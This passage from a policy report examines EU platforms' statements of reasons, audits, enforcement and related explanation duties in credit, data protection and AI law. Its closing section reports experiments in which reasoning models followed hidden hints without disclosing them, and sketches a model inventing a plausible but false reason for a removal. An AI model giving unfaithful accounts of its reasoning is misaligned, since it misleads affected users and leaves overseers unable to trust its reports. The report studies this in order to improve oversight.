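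Under Article 17(4), an explanation is meant to help users appeal better, but the studies were not designed to test whether it does. If it does, users with weak cases should appeal less often and those with strong cases more often. The platform's reversal rate would then rise even if it made no more mistakes. A large platform could test this by sending specific explanations to one random group of users and its usual text to another, then comparing how many in each group appealed and how many won.

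## Who can verify a statement of reasons

The European Commission's software checks that every statement of reasons is well formed, and researchers have checked whether the statements agree with the platforms' own reports. Checking whether a statement is true of the case is harder because it takes evidence from outside the statement, such as the post itself and the platform's log of how it reached the decision.

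Brandes demonstrated the problem with an invented record of a decision about how to label an item in a dataset. In the true version, two people had outvoted a third, and a computer model's label had matched the third person's. Brandes then changed 15 values so that everyone appeared to have agreed. The false version passed all four of the study's automated checks, including those for empty answers and for contradictions between fields. Software that reads only the record can't distinguish a true record from a false one in the same form.

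| Who checks | Form | Agreement with other records | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | Yes | Yes, against the platform's other disclosures | No |
| The affected user | Yes, for the notice | Sometimes, if they can find the public copy | Partly: they know the post but not how the platform decided |
| Vetted researchers | Yes | Yes | For a sample, if the platform supplies the content and logs |
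| Auditors | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they test individual cases |
| Regulators | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they demand the evidence |

The public can't confirm that a statement of reasons is true without seeing the content, but it can sometimes prove one false. For example, TikTok statements that date a restriction before the user posted the content must be wrong. When X's filings contradict its own report on automation, at least one of them must be wrong.

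### What the public can download, and for how long

The European Commission's *Research API* describes an interface that lets researchers' software send queries directly, as an alternative to the search page and the daily files. Users need an EU account and an access token, which they request by email. They can count and group statements by platform, decision ground or automation label, but each query returns at most 1,000 rows. The interface is therefore good for counting how often a platform uses a certain phrase, but studying every statement requires the daily files.

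Papaevangelou and Votta had to restart their data collection because the Commission made unannounced changes to how it compiled the data files.

Statements stay on the search page and in the research interface for 180 days, and the daily files stay online for 540 days. The statement about the TikTok misinformation video of 18 May 2026 should have left the search page in mid-November 2026, and its daily file should expire about a year later. Researchers who want to study longer trends have to keep their own archives.

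The 540-day limit also makes it hard to check the platforms' yearly audits. Google's second audit covered the year from 1 June 2024, and the file for the first day would have expired around 23 November 2025. According to Compact (2026), a Dutch professional journal, platforms published that round of audit reports in late November and early December. Anyone who wanted to compare an auditor's conclusions with the earliest filings had to save those filings before the report was published.

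### Researchers with access to internal data

Article 40 of the DSA could give outsiders the missing evidence. It lets vetted researchers request internal data from very large platforms to study systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content, and the measures against them. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the procedure. Its preamble lists archives of moderated content, data on moderation systems, and logs of changes to those systems among the data researchers can request.

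Researchers apply through an online portal. The regulator in the country where the platform is based checks their affiliation, funding, independence from commercial interests and plans for protecting the data. If it approves the application, it sends the platform a formal request and decides how the researchers will get access, for example through a secure computing environment. The platform can ask for changes, but commercial concerns do not automatically justify a refusal.

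Researchers must also justify asking for data they could get elsewhere, and the European Commission accepts the poor quality of the other source as a possible justification. The published criticism of the database could therefore help researchers obtain the original records.

*Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* proposes a way to use such access. Researchers would obtain all the content a platform moderated in a certain period, use AI to classify it as hate speech, nudity and so on, and reconstruct the statement of reasons for each item. Comparing these statements with the ones the platform filed could reveal missing statements and wrong categories on a large scale. A mismatch might be the AI's mistake, though, and a match would show only that the stated rule fits the content. The platform may have applied a different one.

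A smaller check by hand might be more convincing. Suppose that 5% of a platform's statements are false. The number of randomly chosen statements needed to estimate that share to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, is

n = 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01² ≈ 1,825

At ten minutes each, that is about 300 hours of work, almost regardless of how many statements the platform files. The researchers should draw the sample from the public files and then ask the platform for the matching content and logs. That way, the platform could not choose flattering cases and would already have committed to an explanation for each one. The database would be useful for this even if all its explanations were poor. To find decisions that the platform never filed, the researchers would have to start from its internal logs instead.

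Nobody seems to have published such a check yet. Researchers could do one only for very large platforms, and they would have to present it as a study of systemic risk. A platform may also have deleted the content, and under the regulation, the fact that data doesn't exist can be a reason for not supplying it.

Researchers have had trouble even with easier requests. *Improving Regulatory Oversight*, written before the new procedure existed, describes application forms that were hard to find and replies that were slow and vague. SCL's *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025) reports the Commission's preliminary finding that both companies may have made it burdensome for researchers to get even public data, often leaving them with partial or unreliable data.

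### What the auditors checked

Article 37 requires every very large platform to pay for an independent audit each year. Auditors can ask for internal records, so they are well placed to check whether statements are true. For each obligation, they give an opinion that is positive, positive with comments or negative.

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the reports on 23 platforms and search engines. In a year, the share of negative opinions fell from 26% to 5% for Article 17(1), the basic duty to give a statement, and from 26% to 14% for Article 24(5), the duty to file statements publicly. The table shows the opinions from the later round.

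| Obligation | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17(1): give a statement | 62% | 19% | 5% | 14% |
| 17(3): minimum contents | 57% | 29% | 9% | 5% |
| 17(4): clear, precise and specific | 46% | 31% | 15% | 8% |
| 24(5): file it publicly | 68% | 4% | 14% | 14% |

Article 17(4), which sets the standard of precision, is the part of the law that standard wording is most likely to breach. It has the worst results in the table, and fewer auditors seem to have assessed it than Article 17(3). The percentages fit a total of 13 reports for Article 17(4) and 21 for Article 17(3). Google's *DSA Audit Report* (2025) for its app store, Google Play, lists Article 17(4) as "not applicable". Some auditors may have covered it under another paragraph.

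According to KPMG, auditors found that many statements lacked legal references, information on automation or redress options, and that some platforms sent them late or not at all. Some filed duplicates or failed to file statements because they monitored only part of the process. The auditors' remedies included standardised templates, which would help with missing information but could make the explanations even more uniform.

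The accounting firm BDO audited X for the period from August 2024 to June 2025 and concluded in *X’s Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) that X complied with Articles 17(3), 17(4) and 24(5). To check the contents of the statements, BDO questioned staff and inspected an enforcement notice sent to a user, although the published version of the report omits details of what BDO examined. BDO judged whether the templates were "clear and specific" against a benchmark that X had provided.

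BDO confirmed that X had scheduled an hourly upload of its public filings, programmed to exclude personal data. It also inspected some statements and found that X had filed them without undue delay. None of the four steps BDO lists compares the number of statements with the number of moderation actions, so an hourly upload that left out most of X's decisions could have passed. X filed almost no statements in the 56 days after the audit period ended.

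DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) reports that X also replaced its auditor, FTI Consulting, which had written a relatively critical first audit, while the other platforms kept theirs. Any auditor whose client can replace it has a reason to avoid harsh conclusions, though one replacement doesn't prove that X wanted a more lenient auditor. FTI still rated Pornhub as non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, as Scott and Jahangir note in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (2026).

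Auditors also tolerate some errors. Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) states that its services met 94% of 352 audited obligations, and that the usual threshold for failure is an error rate above 5% or a control that worked for less than 95% of the period. At Google Shopping's 2023 rate of 6.8 million statements a day, a 5% threshold would allow up to 340,000 defective statements daily without a negative opinion, unless the auditor considered the errors serious for another reason. The report lists no outstanding recommendations on Article 17 or 24(5), but it omits problems Google fixed during the audit.

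According to the European Ombudsman, platforms must publish the audit reports within three months of receiving them but can remove confidential parts. Outsiders have struggled to get the full versions of related documents. In May 2026 the Ombudsman found that the Commission had wrongly refused to consider individually whether it could release more of X's risk assessment, according to Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman confirms maladministration by Commission*.

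Some of the 2026 audit reports had not been published when Scott and Jahangir wrote on 1 December. They have built a searchable library of the reports, which should make it easier to check whether auditors have started testing individual statements.

### What regulators have done

The Commission could check whether any very large platform's statements of reasons are true. It can demand information, carry out inspections and order access to databases and algorithms. If it suspects a breach, it can issue preliminary findings. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the company may then examine the file, reply in writing and try to fix the problem before the Commission decides whether to impose a fine.

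No regulator seems to have fined a platform or issued a final decision over a bad statement of reasons so far. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for the misleading design of its blue checkmark, faults in its public archive of advertisements and barriers to researchers' access to public data. The €550 million fine on AliExpress, which Scott and Jahangir mention, concerned illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products. When BDO finished its audit, the Commission was investigating X under ten provisions of the DSA, but not Article 17 or 24(5).

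The Commission came closest to enforcing Article 17 in its case about Meta's complaint forms, which ended in commitments on appeals rather than on explanations. The Court of Amsterdam found that X had breached Article 17, but it did so in a private claim, and the breach brought no penalty.

Regulators have had other priorities. By January 2026, KPMG had counted 58 requests for information and 15 investigations by the Commission. The requests were mostly about systemic risks, recommendation systems, advertising and minors, which can all affect far more people than one poor explanation. But a standard text used in millions of statements also affects many people, and a regulator could assess it once instead of case by case.

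The Commission could also issue guidance on how specific an explanation must be. The European Commission's *Press statement of the European Board for Digital Services* (2026), from a November meeting of national regulators, welcomes the Commission's plan to write guidelines on advertising archives. The statement's summary of the regulators' 2027 priorities covers minors, consumers, illegal content and trust in information, but not statements of reasons.

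### Whether flawed records are still useful

Papaevangelou and Votta make the best case for the database. They distinguish transparency, in which a company chooses what to publish about itself, from observability, in which many outsiders can monitor its behavior over time. Because platforms file individual decisions, not just totals, researchers can ask questions the companies did not anticipate.

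X's implausible records show that outsiders can check statements of reasons even when the data are bad. Several research teams noticed that X's filings contradicted its own reports on automation, and they needed no help from X or permission from a regulator. Papaevangelou and Votta point out that the Commission can now use such findings in its proceedings against the company. A company that files millions of inaccurate records will find it difficult to keep them consistent with one another and with everything else it publishes.

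Researchers can also use the database to find patterns that don't depend on the quality of the explanations. Papaevangelou and Votta found that intellectual property dominated YouTube's restrictions after notices from others, while TikTok's and X's were more varied. This suggests that copyright holders have particular influence on YouTube. Researchers could learn this from the options YouTube selected in the database's menus, though not from its standard sentences.

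ITIF judges the DSA's reporting rules much more harshly, concluding that they fail to provide meaningful insight into moderation. Its best evidence is that nearly 90% of the 57.4 million statements it examined used the catch-all category. It also objects that platforms don't have to report whether they applied a restriction outside the EU, so the database can't show whether European rules affect speech elsewhere. Groesch, Birrer and colleagues likewise concluded that the database's design obstructs its official aims.

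ITIF studied only one day of data, but the larger studies support much of its criticism. Papaevangelou and Votta acknowledge that the data are self-reported and lack context, and that platforms could use the database to appear compliant.

Outsiders have learned a lot from the database about how platforms report their decisions, but much less about how they make them. Researchers discovered that X's records were not credible, yet they still don't know how many of its decisions were automated. Two years later, X was still labelling almost all of them as manual, so public exposure alone did not correct the records. The researchers' discovery is a good argument for keeping the database, but a regulator has to act on what outsiders find.

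### Which repairs would help

More mandatory fields would be useful where the platform already has a definite answer, such as the address of its complaint form, the language of the content or whether it later reversed the decision. They would do less for explanations because, as Brandes points out, a platform can fill in a required field without answering the question. ITIF wants a field showing whether a restriction also applied outside the EU. Platforms could easily fill it in automatically, though they might argue that the DSA gives the Commission no right to ask for it.

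Automatic validation could catch more mistakes than it does now. Brandes created 164 faulty records by introducing one defect at a time into three invented records. A basic check of structure rejected all 51 that lacked a required section, but none of the other 113, which had problems such as empty answers or contradictory fields. Additional checks caught the rest. The test doesn't show how well the additional checks would work on real records, because Brandes designed both the checks and the defects.

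The Commission's software could easily detect a restriction dated before the post. But if it rejected the statement, the platform might enter a more convenient date, as at least one platform has already done when it didn't know the real date. Accepting the statement with a visible warning might lead to more honest reporting.

Brandes notes that software can also find standard wording by comparing many statements, though it can't recognise it in a single one. The Commission could publish the most common explanation on each platform and the share of statements that use it. This would cost little, require no new information from companies and reveal the vaguest texts. Some repetition is justified, so a high share should prompt a closer look rather than an automatic penalty.

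Clearer definitions would do the most to make records consistent, because platforms can't report comparable figures until they know what counts as one action or a partially automated decision. Researchers could also compare the platforms' filings with the yearly reports that the DSA requires trusted flaggers to publish on their notices and what each platform did about them. These reports are independent of the platforms but cover only a tiny share of moderation.

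None of these changes would connect a statement to the content it concerns. Papaevangelou and Votta quote Leerssen's suggestion that platforms include web addresses or other unique identifiers where possible. But an address could identify the user, and it would be of little use once the platform removed the post.

Another option is a file hash, a short code that software calculates from a file. Anyone with the same file can calculate the same code, but nobody can reconstruct a video from it. If a platform published the hash of a removed video, the user could prove which video the statement was about. If the platform later sent a dispute body something else, such as the user's profile bio, the body could detect the substitution because the hash would not match.

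With an ordinary hash, changing a single pixel produces a different code, so the platform would have to calculate the hash from the exact file it reviewed and let the user download that file. Short texts are also easy to guess, so someone who suspected that a person had posted a certain insult could calculate its hash and search the database for it. The platform could prevent this by adding a long random number to the content before hashing it and giving that number only to the user, who could then share it with a dispute body or researcher. Even so, the hash would prove only which item the statement concerned, not that the explanation was true.

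The ten-question test in *Record Sufficiency* instead checks whether a record contains enough for someone to understand and challenge the decision. Adding some of its questions would improve the form. A host or seller would benefit from knowing what would lift a restriction, and an appeals reviewer would benefit from knowing whether anyone could reach the same decision from the same evidence. But Brandes has not tested whether readers do better with such records.

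The full test would also be excessive for most of the database. Brandes argues that a decision record is needed only where the matter was not already settled, and that an ordinary log is otherwise enough. Suspending an account over an ambiguous joke would probably require a decision record, but removing another copy of a known image rarely would. The Commission could start by requiring the fuller record for account suspensions and for decisions that a platform upholds on appeal. There are far fewer of these decisions than the billions of statements in the database, and the users they affect have the greatest need for an explanation that someone else can check.

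## Explanation duties in credit, data protection and AI law

Organisations also use software to refuse loans, reject job applicants and suspend delivery riders. These decisions usually matter more to the person affected than the removal of a post, and a bank or employer makes far fewer decisions than Facebook or Google Shopping. If platforms' explanations are vague because of volume, explanations in these fields should be better.

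The table compares the statement of reasons with five other duties. Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give reasons. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's privacy law, and the AI Act is its 2024 law on artificial intelligence. The Platform Work Directive covers people who get work through apps, and the European Media Freedom Act protects news organisations and other media.

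| Duty | Trigger | What the explanation must contain | Recipient | Public record | Who checks | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 17 | Restriction of content or an account as illegal or against the terms | Restriction, facts, use of automation, rule, why the content breaks it, redress | The user, automatically | Yes, of individual decisions | The Commission, national regulators, auditors | Complaint to the platform, dispute body, court |
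| US credit notice | Refusal of credit, or certain unfavourable changes to existing credit | The principal reasons | The applicant, automatically or on request, as the lender chooses | No, except coded reasons for many home loans | Federal agencies | Damages; no right to a new decision |
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Meaningful information about the logic involved | The person, on request | No | Data protection authorities | Human review, complaint, court, compensation |
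| AI Act, Article 86 | Decision based on a high-risk system's output, with similar effects that the person considers harmful | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The person, on request | No | Market surveillance authorities | Complaint to the authority |
| Platform Work Directive | Decision about a worker that an automated system takes or supports | An explanation; written reasons for suspensions, refused pay and similar decisions | The worker | No | Labour and data protection authorities | Review within two weeks, then correction or compensation |
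| Media Freedom Act, Article 18 | A very large platform plans to restrict a media provider's content under its terms | A statement of reasons | The media provider, before the restriction | Yearly totals | Mainly media regulators | 24 hours to reply first |

### How US credit notices work

Congress banned discrimination in lending in 1974 and added the duty to give reasons two years later. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes two purposes of this duty. One is to discourage discrimination, which works only if the reasons are the real ones. Otherwise a lender could reject someone because of their race and give an innocuous reason. The other is to educate applicants so they can correct errors or improve their next application.

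The lender has 30 days to notify someone who has submitted a complete application. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, states in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender can't leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant may not see why it matters, as with "age of automobile". The CFPB doesn't set a number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

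This requires faithfulness more explicitly than anything in Article 17 of the DSA. It requires less specificity, because the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is enough as a reason, and most people would guess that theirs was too short. "Type of occupation", which appears in one of the official sample letters, is less useful because the applicant can't tell which occupations score better.

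Regulation B also rules out some empty explanations. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, a guide from the trade association America's Credit Unions, quotes the rule that a lender may not simply cite its "internal standards or policies" or a failure to reach the qualifying score. An American lender could not use the equivalent of Facebook's standard sentence about violating its terms of use.

The CFPB's commentary is also clearer than the DSA about decisions that combine software and people. If an applicant fails the automated scoring, the reasons must come from the factors scored. If the applicant passes but a loan officer refuses the application, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed. If the score is borderline and the officer's assessment leads to a refusal, they must come from both. Platforms have no comparable instructions for decisions they report as "partially automated".

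Even these rules leave some doubt about what a principal reason is. A scorecard adds up points for each factor, and the commentary allows the lender to find the reasons by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for either people who barely passed or all applicants. In this invented example, the applicant has 65 points and needs 110.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who barely passed | Average of all applicants | Gap to those who barely passed | Gap to all |
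|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 40 | 55 | 75 | 15 | 35 |
| Length of residence | 5 | 25 | 28 | 20 | 23 |
| Existing debts | 20 | 30 | 48 | 10 | 28 |

If the lender gives two reasons, they are length of residence and payment history under the first method, and payment history and existing debts under the second. Length of residence is the most important reason under the first method and the least important under the second. Both methods are accepted, but the two letters would give the applicant different advice.

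### Whether the US guidance on AI still stands

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) took the position that lenders must give specific reasons even when they use complex algorithms. *Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that ticking reasons on the official sample list is enough only if those reasons are specific and are the principal ones. For example, a lender that cut someone's credit limit because of their spending behaviour would probably have to say more than "purchasing history".

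The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The duty to give reasons still applies because it comes from the statute and Regulation B. The most important limit on the sample list also remains. Under the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002*, lenders should not tick the closest reason on the list if it isn't the one they used. For instance, a lender that considers only bank references should write "insufficient bank references" instead of "insufficient credit references". But lenders no longer have the bureau's account of how specific a reason must be when a model uses unusual data.

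The CFPB amended Regulation B, effective 21 July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists three changes, none of which changes the notices. One may still make them less useful, because it removes the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a neutral factor that disproportionately excluded a protected group. An applicant who learns of such a factor from a notice can now do less about it under Regulation B.

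### Standard wording where the stakes are higher

Standard wording is common in credit notices by design. The CFPB's main sample form has a checklist of 23 reasons, such as "Unable to verify income" and "Bankruptcy", plus "Other, specify". Lenders don't have to use the form, but those who use it properly satisfy the duty to explain.

The checklist nevertheless allows more variety than many platforms' texts. A lender that ticks between one and four of the 23 reasons can produce 10,902 different notices:

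23 + 253 + 1,771 + 8,855 = 10,902

If all possible combinations of reasons were equally common, a credit notice would provide about 13.4 bits of information. Facebook described the facts using one of two sentences, which can provide at most one bit. Real credit notices must provide far less than 13.4 bits because some reasons are much more common than others. Still, a set of short standard phrases can distinguish many cases if each phrase names a factor and the lender can combine them.

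Lenders have also used standard phrases that explain too little. In *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corporation*, a lender told a loan applicant that "credit references are insufficient". Fischl argued that the actual grounds were his short credit history and a loan that was too large given his existing debts. A federal appeals court agreed in 1983 that the notice was inadequate. He needed to know the actual grounds to decide whether to wait, borrow less or pay off a debt.

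More recent evidence suggests that some lenders don't check whether their reasons are faithful. The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025) reports on examinations of institutions that use credit scoring models. According to a summary on the legal blog Financial Services Perspectives, *CFPB Examinations Highlight Fair Lending Risks in Credit Scoring Models* (2025), examiners found that certain institutions had not done enough to ensure that their notices complied, and told them to test how they identify the principal reasons. The findings don't show how many notices were wrong, and the institutions could not have known without such tests.

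Surveys suggest that the explanations often fail to educate people. CNNMoney (2014) reported on a survey of 200 lenders by VantageScore, a credit scoring company, in which only 10% said their customers understood reason codes well. The survey asked lenders rather than borrowers, and it concerned the codes that accompany a credit score, which the CFPB treats as separate from the reasons for a refusal. The trade publication PYMNTS surveyed 2,199 people for *63% of Cardholders Don’t Understand Credit Limit Decisions*, but the headline figure covers credit limit decisions in general, including increases that nobody requested. Neither survey tested whether people understood a particular notice.

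There is much less evidence on credit notices than on moderation, because no public collection of the notices exists. The closest thing is the data that many US mortgage lenders must publish about individual applications, which include up to four coded reasons for each refusal. Researchers can count those codes, but the data don't include the letters sent to applicants.

Lenders also use standard wording, which is good enough evidence to reject volume as its main cause. The more important difference between lenders and platforms is the legal minimum. A lender's standard phrase must name a factor the lender actually used, and a lender that breaks this rule may owe the applicant damages, including up to $10,000 in punitive damages. Danny Mekić, who sued X in Amsterdam, received no compensation for the missing explanation.

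### The GDPR after Dun & Bradstreet

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions include decisions needed for a contract or made with the person's explicit consent, but in these cases people can ask for human intervention and contest the decision. Under Article 15, they can also request "meaningful information about the logic involved".

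Scholars argued for years about whether the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gave people a right to an explanation of a particular decision. The phrase "explanation of the decision reached" appears only in its non-binding preamble. The EU's Court of Justice settled the main question in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A woman had been unable to get a mobile phone contract because an algorithm judged her a poor credit risk. She asked how the assessment had worked, but the company that produced it refused to say, partly because it claimed the information was a trade secret.

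The Court held that people have a genuine right to an explanation. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, quotes the Court as requiring the company to explain the "procedure and principles" that produced the result of the "actual" profiling. A general description of how scoring works would therefore not be enough, and neither would a complex formula, since most people could not understand it. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which then weighs the interests of both sides.

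The word "solely" still leaves the largest gap. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) notes that many scholars doubt the right's effectiveness because so many decisions are not solely automated. The Court narrowed the gap in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, by ruling that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A company can still avoid the rule by giving an employee a real say in each case, or try to avoid it by falsely claiming to have done so.

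Facebook and Instagram already avoid labelling decisions "fully automated" under the DSA, where the label doesn't affect whether users get an explanation. Companies have a stronger reason to avoid the label under the GDPR, because calling a decision partly human could remove the user's right to an explanation.

The July 2026 amendments to the AI Act did not change the GDPR, but a separate law that the Commission proposed in November 2025 would reword its Article 22.

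### When Article 86 of the AI Act applies

Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions based on the output of a high-risk AI system, even if a person makes the final choice. The deployer, meaning the organisation using the system, must provide "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The relevant systems are listed in Annex III, which covers uses such as recruitment, education and credit scoring, but not ordinary content moderation.

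The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where EU law does not already provide that right, so the GDPR comes first for solely automated decisions. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article 86 therefore "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR. That seems too pessimistic about hiring and lending, where an employee may often approve or reject the software's recommendation, because the GDPR's right to an explanation does not cover decisions made that way.

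It is unclear whether anyone can use the right yet. The Austrian Social Ministry (2025) told consumers that it would apply from 2 August 2026, when most of the AI Act took effect. Days before that date, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, entered into force. The text published by the Council of the EU (2026) postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the European Commission's *Article 86*, a consolidated text as of 27 July 2026, shows no amendment to it. The right has therefore formally applied since August 2026.

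In practice, people probably can't use the Article 86 right to an explanation before December 2027, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk have been postponed. Under the revised Article 111(2), the AI Act also covers high-risk systems already on the market before those rules begin, including every Annex III system in use today, only if their designs change significantly after that date. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) likewise concludes that the practical reach of Article 86 follows the high-risk timetable. No court seems to have ruled on the point.

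Under Article 111(2), a bank that installs a scoring system in November 2027 and never significantly changes it could argue that it never owes anyone an explanation under Article 86. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

Enforcement is also behind schedule. People will be able to complain to market surveillance authorities, but Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) reports that several EU countries had yet to appoint all the authorities they need.

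### When the organisation explaining did not build the system

A platform that removes a post under its own rules usually knows which rule it applied, but the deployer of an AI system may know much less about how a decision was made. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) describes a chain in which one company supplies a general-purpose model, another builds recruitment software on it, and a human resources department uses the software. The department has to answer the rejected applicant but depends on what those two companies disclose.

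*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes that software providers supply standard documentation that deployers could use to write their explanations. Article 13 of the AI Act requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret, but this is one of the duties postponed to December 2027. If Article 86 bound deployers now, they would have to explain decisions before providers had to give them what they need to do so.

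Opinions also differ on how much an explanation should cover. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) uses credit scoring to argue that methods for generating explanations are inadequate and that the law should interpret "explanation" broadly. BEUC wants the explanation to reveal possible breaches of the AI Act, such as biased data or missing human oversight, so that people can complain about them. The Court's reasoning in *Dun & Bradstreet* supports the general idea that an explanation must help people use their other rights. But breaches such as neglected oversight are a matter for inspectors, because a company would be unlikely to admit them in a letter to a rejected applicant, and the applicant could not check.

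### App workers and news media

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the Platform Work Directive into national law, so there is little evidence yet of how it works in practice. A labour platform that suspends a worker's account or refuses to pay for work must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. This applies even if software only supported the decision, so the duty avoids the GDPR's limit to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The worker can also discuss the reasons with a contact person at the company, a right the DSA does not give users who receive a vague statement of reasons.

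The European Media Freedom Act instead changes when platforms must explain a decision. In an answer to the European Parliament, Commission Executive Vice-President Virkkunen (2026) said that very large platforms must send media providers a statement of reasons and give them 24 hours to reply before restricting their content under the platforms' terms. The platform can then correct a mistake before it does harm, which matters for news that may be worthless a day later. Waiting for a reply would be impractical for most moderation decisions and dangerous for some. A poor explanation would also limit how useful the reply can be, as with Meta's promised text box for appeals.

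### Which lessons from moderation carry over

The DSA's vague legal standard left platforms to decide how precise their explanations should be, which is the clearest warning for the newer laws. Article 86 of the AI Act, which requires "clear and meaningful" explanations, is no more exact. BEUC has asked for official guidelines. These would be most useful if, like Regulation B, they listed statements that are never sufficient, such as a reference to company policy or a low score. The Commission could publish a similar list for Article 17 of the DSA.

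Experience under the DSA also suggests that rights are weak when they depend on a request. Users appealed fewer than 2% of moderation decisions in the first two years, even though platforms had to notify them. People may act even less often if they must ask for an explanation before they can tell whether they have a case. BEUC therefore wants deployers to explain significant decisions without being asked.

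Another advantage of automatic explanations is that they commit the organisation to its reasons when it decides. Brandes points out that US courts judge government agencies on the grounds they gave at the time and are suspicious of reasons supplied later. A lender or employer that doesn't write down its reasons until months later can choose whichever sound best.

Other lessons from platforms do not transfer to lending or hiring. Few banks or employers could justify short explanations by the need to write millions of them a day. Platform users can also compare an explanation with their own post, while loan applicants may never have seen their credit file or score. Applicants therefore depend more on the explanation, but they can also gain more from it, because a named factor may lead them to an error in the file.

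Moderation decisions also differ from many others because the platform claims that someone broke a rule. A job applicant may meet every requirement and still be rejected for ranking eleventh for ten places. Naming a rule would not explain that rejection, and a full explanation would involve the other candidates, whose data the employer usually can't share.

A public database is the hardest part of the DSA to copy. Explanations of refused loans or jobs would contain details of people's debts, health or work history, and removing names might not be enough to protect their privacy. The US mortgage data suggest that publishing coded reasons is feasible, at least for large lenders. But researchers needed the full texts to discover that Google Shopping nearly always used the same one. A bank could send every rejected applicant the same letter for years, and applicants would probably not notice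 because each would see only their own.

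## Explanations written by AI systems

Platforms filed about 26 million statements of reasons a day in November 2026, and a language model could write a different one for every decision. At a hundredth of a cent each, these explanations would cost all platforms together about $2,600 a day, and even at a full cent each they would cost only $260,000. Platforms therefore no longer need standard wording to handle this volume.

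In *Fair Moderation Process*, the legal scholar Husovec (2024) points out that nothing in Article 17 of the DSA prevents an automated system from issuing the statement of reasons, and expects larger platforms to automate more. A generated statement could quote the post, name the rule and explain how the post broke it, which would fix the most visible faults of current statements, but it might not give the real reason for the decision.

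### A specific explanation can be false

Suppose that Ana writes in a local group, "Whoever cut the bus budget should be thrown in the river", and adds a link to a newspaper article about the cuts. The platform's software removes the post because an employee mistakenly added the newspaper's web address to a list of scam sites. The platform then tells a language model to explain the removal and gives it the post and the rulebook, but not the log, so the model looks for a rule that the post might have broken and finds the one on threats.

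| Possible explanation | Specific | Faithful |
|---|---|---|
| "Your post broke our rule on threats." | No | No |
| "The words 'thrown in the river' encourage violence against local officials." | Yes | No |
| "Your post contains a link to a site on our scam list." | No | Yes |
| "Your post links to the Valley Courier, which is on our scam list." | Yes | Yes |

The model would probably write the sentence about the river, which looks like the best statement of reasons in this report so far but could mislead Ana. If she believes it, she will delete the joke and repost the link, and the software will remove that post too. If she appeals, she will defend the joke. The template about the scam list is dull, and the platform could send it to a million people, but after reading it Ana would know to check the link and could tell the platform that the newspaper is real.

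Generated explanations could also make the platform's mistake harder to discover. If 5,000 people share the newspaper's articles in a week, the model might give them thousands of different reasons, such as an insult in one post and a gory detail in another. With the template, they would all receive the same reason and could work out that the newspaper was the problem. Researchers would be worse off too, because they can find standard wording by counting identical texts, and there would be almost none to count. The entropy of the explanations would rise even though they had become less accurate.

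### Experiments on models' stated reasons

The platform could avoid Ana's problem by giving the model the log, but only if separate software made the decision and recorded why. If a language model made the decision by reading the post and the rulebook, the log would contain only that model's own account of its reasons.

Several experiments have tested whether AI systems' explanations of their answers are faithful. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) asked models multiple-choice questions twice, once normally and once with a hint that pointed to a particular answer. Some hints were remarks about an expert's opinion, while others were hidden in the data accompanying the question. If a model switched to the suggested answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, so a faithful explanation would mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the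 hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The explanations that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so length and detail did not indicate that an explanation was faithful.

A moderation system could easily contain similar hints. For example, a note that 40 people had reported a post might lead the model to remove it, and the model might then cite only the post's wording in its explanation.

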